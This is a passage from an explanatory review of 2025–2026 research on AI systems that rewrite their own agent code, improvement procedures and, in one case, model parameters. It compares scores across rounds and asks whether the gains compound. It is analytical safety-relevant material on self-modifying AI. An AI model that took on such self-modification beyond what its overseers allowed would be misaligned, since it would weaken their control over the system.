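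That creates a feedback loop, since a later Gemini can power a later AlphaEvolve. But people chose the problem and put the new code to use, and DeepMind said that the gains were moderate and that each cycle took months. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a 1 per cent saving equals about three days of ordinary progress. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, December 2025) lists AlphaEvolve among systems that modify algorithms. The only system it lists under full recursive self-improvement is the Gödel machine, which exists only in theory.

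### Getting better at improving

The Darwin Gödel Machine used a fixed procedure to decide what an agent should change next. It also relied on the fact that self-modification is a coding task, like the tests used to score the agents. An agent that got better at writing poetry wouldn't necessarily get better at rewriting itself. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore let agents edit the improvement procedure as well. The underlying model, the tests and the method for choosing which agent to modify stayed fixed.

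They ran the new system for 100 rounds on two tasks: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and writing the reward rules for training a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives the median scores of five runs on problems the agents hadn't seen.

| Version | Predicting paper decisions | Writing robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0 | 0.06 |
| Full system | 0.71 | 0.37 |
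| Improvement procedure fixed | 0 | 0.21 |
| No archive | 0 | 0.12 |
| Earlier system, adapted by people to each task | 0.59 | 0.35 |

The starting agent scored zero on the first task because its answers were in the wrong format, which makes the later rise less impressive. The full system's lead over the version people had adapted wasn't statistically significant. On coding, where the original procedure already suited the task, the new system did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine.

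A further experiment tested whether the agents had become better at improving. The researchers took improvement procedures from the earlier runs and applied them to the new task of grading solutions to difficult mathematics problems. Each procedure was held fixed for 50 rounds. The evolved procedures raised the score from 0 to 0.63, but the original procedure left it at 0. Transferring only the improvement procedure gave almost the whole gain, while transferring only the task-solving code gave a score of 0.10. The agents had added records of past scores and notes on which changes had worked.

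This is the clearest demonstration so far that a program can improve its own ability to improve, although part of the gain may again have come from fixing the answers' format. There was much less evidence that the gains compound. When the researchers let the agents keep modifying their procedures for 200 rounds, those that began with an evolved procedure had a head start but finished at 0.64, compared with 0.61 for those that began from scratch, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

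Yampolskiy calls an outcome like this an "attractor" and gives the self-compiling compiler as his example. The LessWrong commenter who called recursive self-improvement an attractor meant nearly the opposite.

### Whether later rounds gain more

Other systems from 2026 have also improved over several rounds, but none has shown clearly growing gains. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², which rewrites the code of an agent that does AI research. Each candidate version of the agent worked on a set of research tasks with a fixed budget, and AIDE² scored its solutions on data that the candidate couldn't access. The model inside the agent stayed the same.

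In eight days, the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, raising the score from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that the company's staff had developed over two years scored 0.749. Five of the seven improvements came in the first 50 attempts and only two in the next 49. Two other full runs produced two and four improvements. The final agent also matched or beat the human-designed one on four benchmarks not used for selection, including a weather-forecasting problem unlike any of the selection tasks.

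In the main run, however, the human-designed agent proposed every rewrite and the improved research agent proposed none, so the run doesn't fully pass the survey's test. In a separate "ignition test", the researchers let an agent that the system had found in its first 50 attempts propose the rewrites, and compared it with the human-designed agent over three runs each. After 50 attempts, their average scores were 0.780 and 0.782. The newer agent got close to its final score in about 20 attempts instead of 40, but three runs are too few to rule out chance.

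Srikanth and colleagues said that more runs would be too expensive. Lenat had the same problem, because to test an improver, researchers have to test many of the things it improves.

*The Trinity* (2026) reports four rounds of improvement to agents that work with text and images, while the underlying model stayed fixed. The first round brought the largest gain. The next three together added 9.4 points on the 28 benchmarks used for training and 6.4 points on 18 others.

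In *RSI-Env* (2026), an agent could change both the software around its model and the model's parameters. It first improved the software, which raised its score on short factual questions from 82 to 85 per cent. The improved system then wrote 48 training examples and trained the model on them, and the score rose to 88 per cent. The agent used one improvement to make another, but two steps are too few to establish a trend.

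Shrinking gains on tests like these are weaker evidence against compounding than they seem, because an upper limit on the score eventually forces gains to shrink, as *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* found. If the limit is 1 and a program starts at 0.7, its later gains can't total more than 0.3, however good it becomes at improving itself. The two steps in *RSI-Env* raised the score by the same number of points, but the first removed 17 per cent of the remaining errors and the second removed 20 per cent. The ignition test avoids some of this difficulty because it compares two improvers from the same starting point.

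The resources used in the search matter too. *Dalek* (2026) cites a finding that, with equal budgets, automatically evolving the software around a model doesn't consistently beat spending more computing power on each answer. The same work found that the gains often failed to carry over to new tasks. AIDE²'s results show that gains sometimes do carry over, but its equal budgets covered only the agents' work on each task, not the eight days of searching.

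### Whether a program has to represent itself

One explanation for these limits is that the programs have too little information about themselves. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, which proposed a threshold in a system's access to itself, relies on a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene, which implies that a program can obtain a complete description of its own code and compute with it. Zhang and colleagues use the theorem to build a program that simulates itself, which would let it examine the effects of a change before making it. They also prove that no general method can decide whether a given change is an improvement.

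They argue that current language models fall short of this because a model can't inspect all its own parameters and does only a limited amount of computation for each piece of text. They think improvement below the threshold is possible but likely to remain partial, depend on outside help or break down.

The experiments show that a program needs more than a description of itself to improve itself. EURISKO had an explicit description of its own control code but still broke that code whenever it changed it. In the Self-Taught Optimizer, all three models received the improver's complete code, but one made it better and two made it worse. The models differed in their skill at using the description. However, the proposal also requires a system to use its self-description, and GPT-3.5's changes could count as a failure to foresee their effects.

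A program can also make a long series of improvements without a complete description of itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents could read their own code but not the parameters of the model that ran it. They didn't have to predict what a change would do, because the system could test it. Trial and error can therefore replace some self-knowledge, though many attempts fail.

None of this refutes the proposal, which concerns complete and fully autonomous self-improvement, because none of these programs came close to that. A system that understood itself better would plausibly waste fewer attempts and keep improving for longer. Researchers could test this by giving some agents accurate information about how their underlying model works and comparing their gains over many rounds with those of agents without it.

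### What the loops needed

All the programs that made progress had a reliable score, and scoring errors show why that matters. A bug in the Self-Taught Optimizer's scoring once let solutions score more than 1,000 per cent for accuracy. A noisy score can also do lasting damage, because a bad rewrite that passes by luck becomes the starting point for the next. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which language models without outside feedback couldn't correct their own reasoning and often made it worse. The experiment is good evidence that the models of the time needed an outside check, but it doesn't show that every later model will.

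The Self-Taught Optimizer provides direct evidence that self-improvement needs a capable starting model, though only on one puzzle. More ability doesn't always help once a system is good enough, since *RSI-Env* found that stronger outside improvers didn't consistently produce better results.

The best evidence that variety in the search helps is that both the Darwin Gödel Machine and its 2026 successor did much worse without their archives of old versions. But AIDE² always modified the best agent it had found so far and still made seven improvements, so an archive isn't essential in every design. How a system chooses among old versions may also matter. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent partly by how well its descendants perform, because an agent with a modest score may have excellent descendants.

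A program must also be able to change the parts that limit it. In the same two experiments, progress slowed or stopped when the researchers kept the improvement procedure fixed. The next limit is plausibly the model itself, whose parameters stayed fixed in nearly all these systems. The evidence for this is still thin and consists mainly of AlphaEvolve's 1 per cent saving and one round of training in *RSI-Env*. A stronger test would let a system retrain its own model many times, with the same amount of computation in each round, and measure whether each new model was better than the last at producing its successor.
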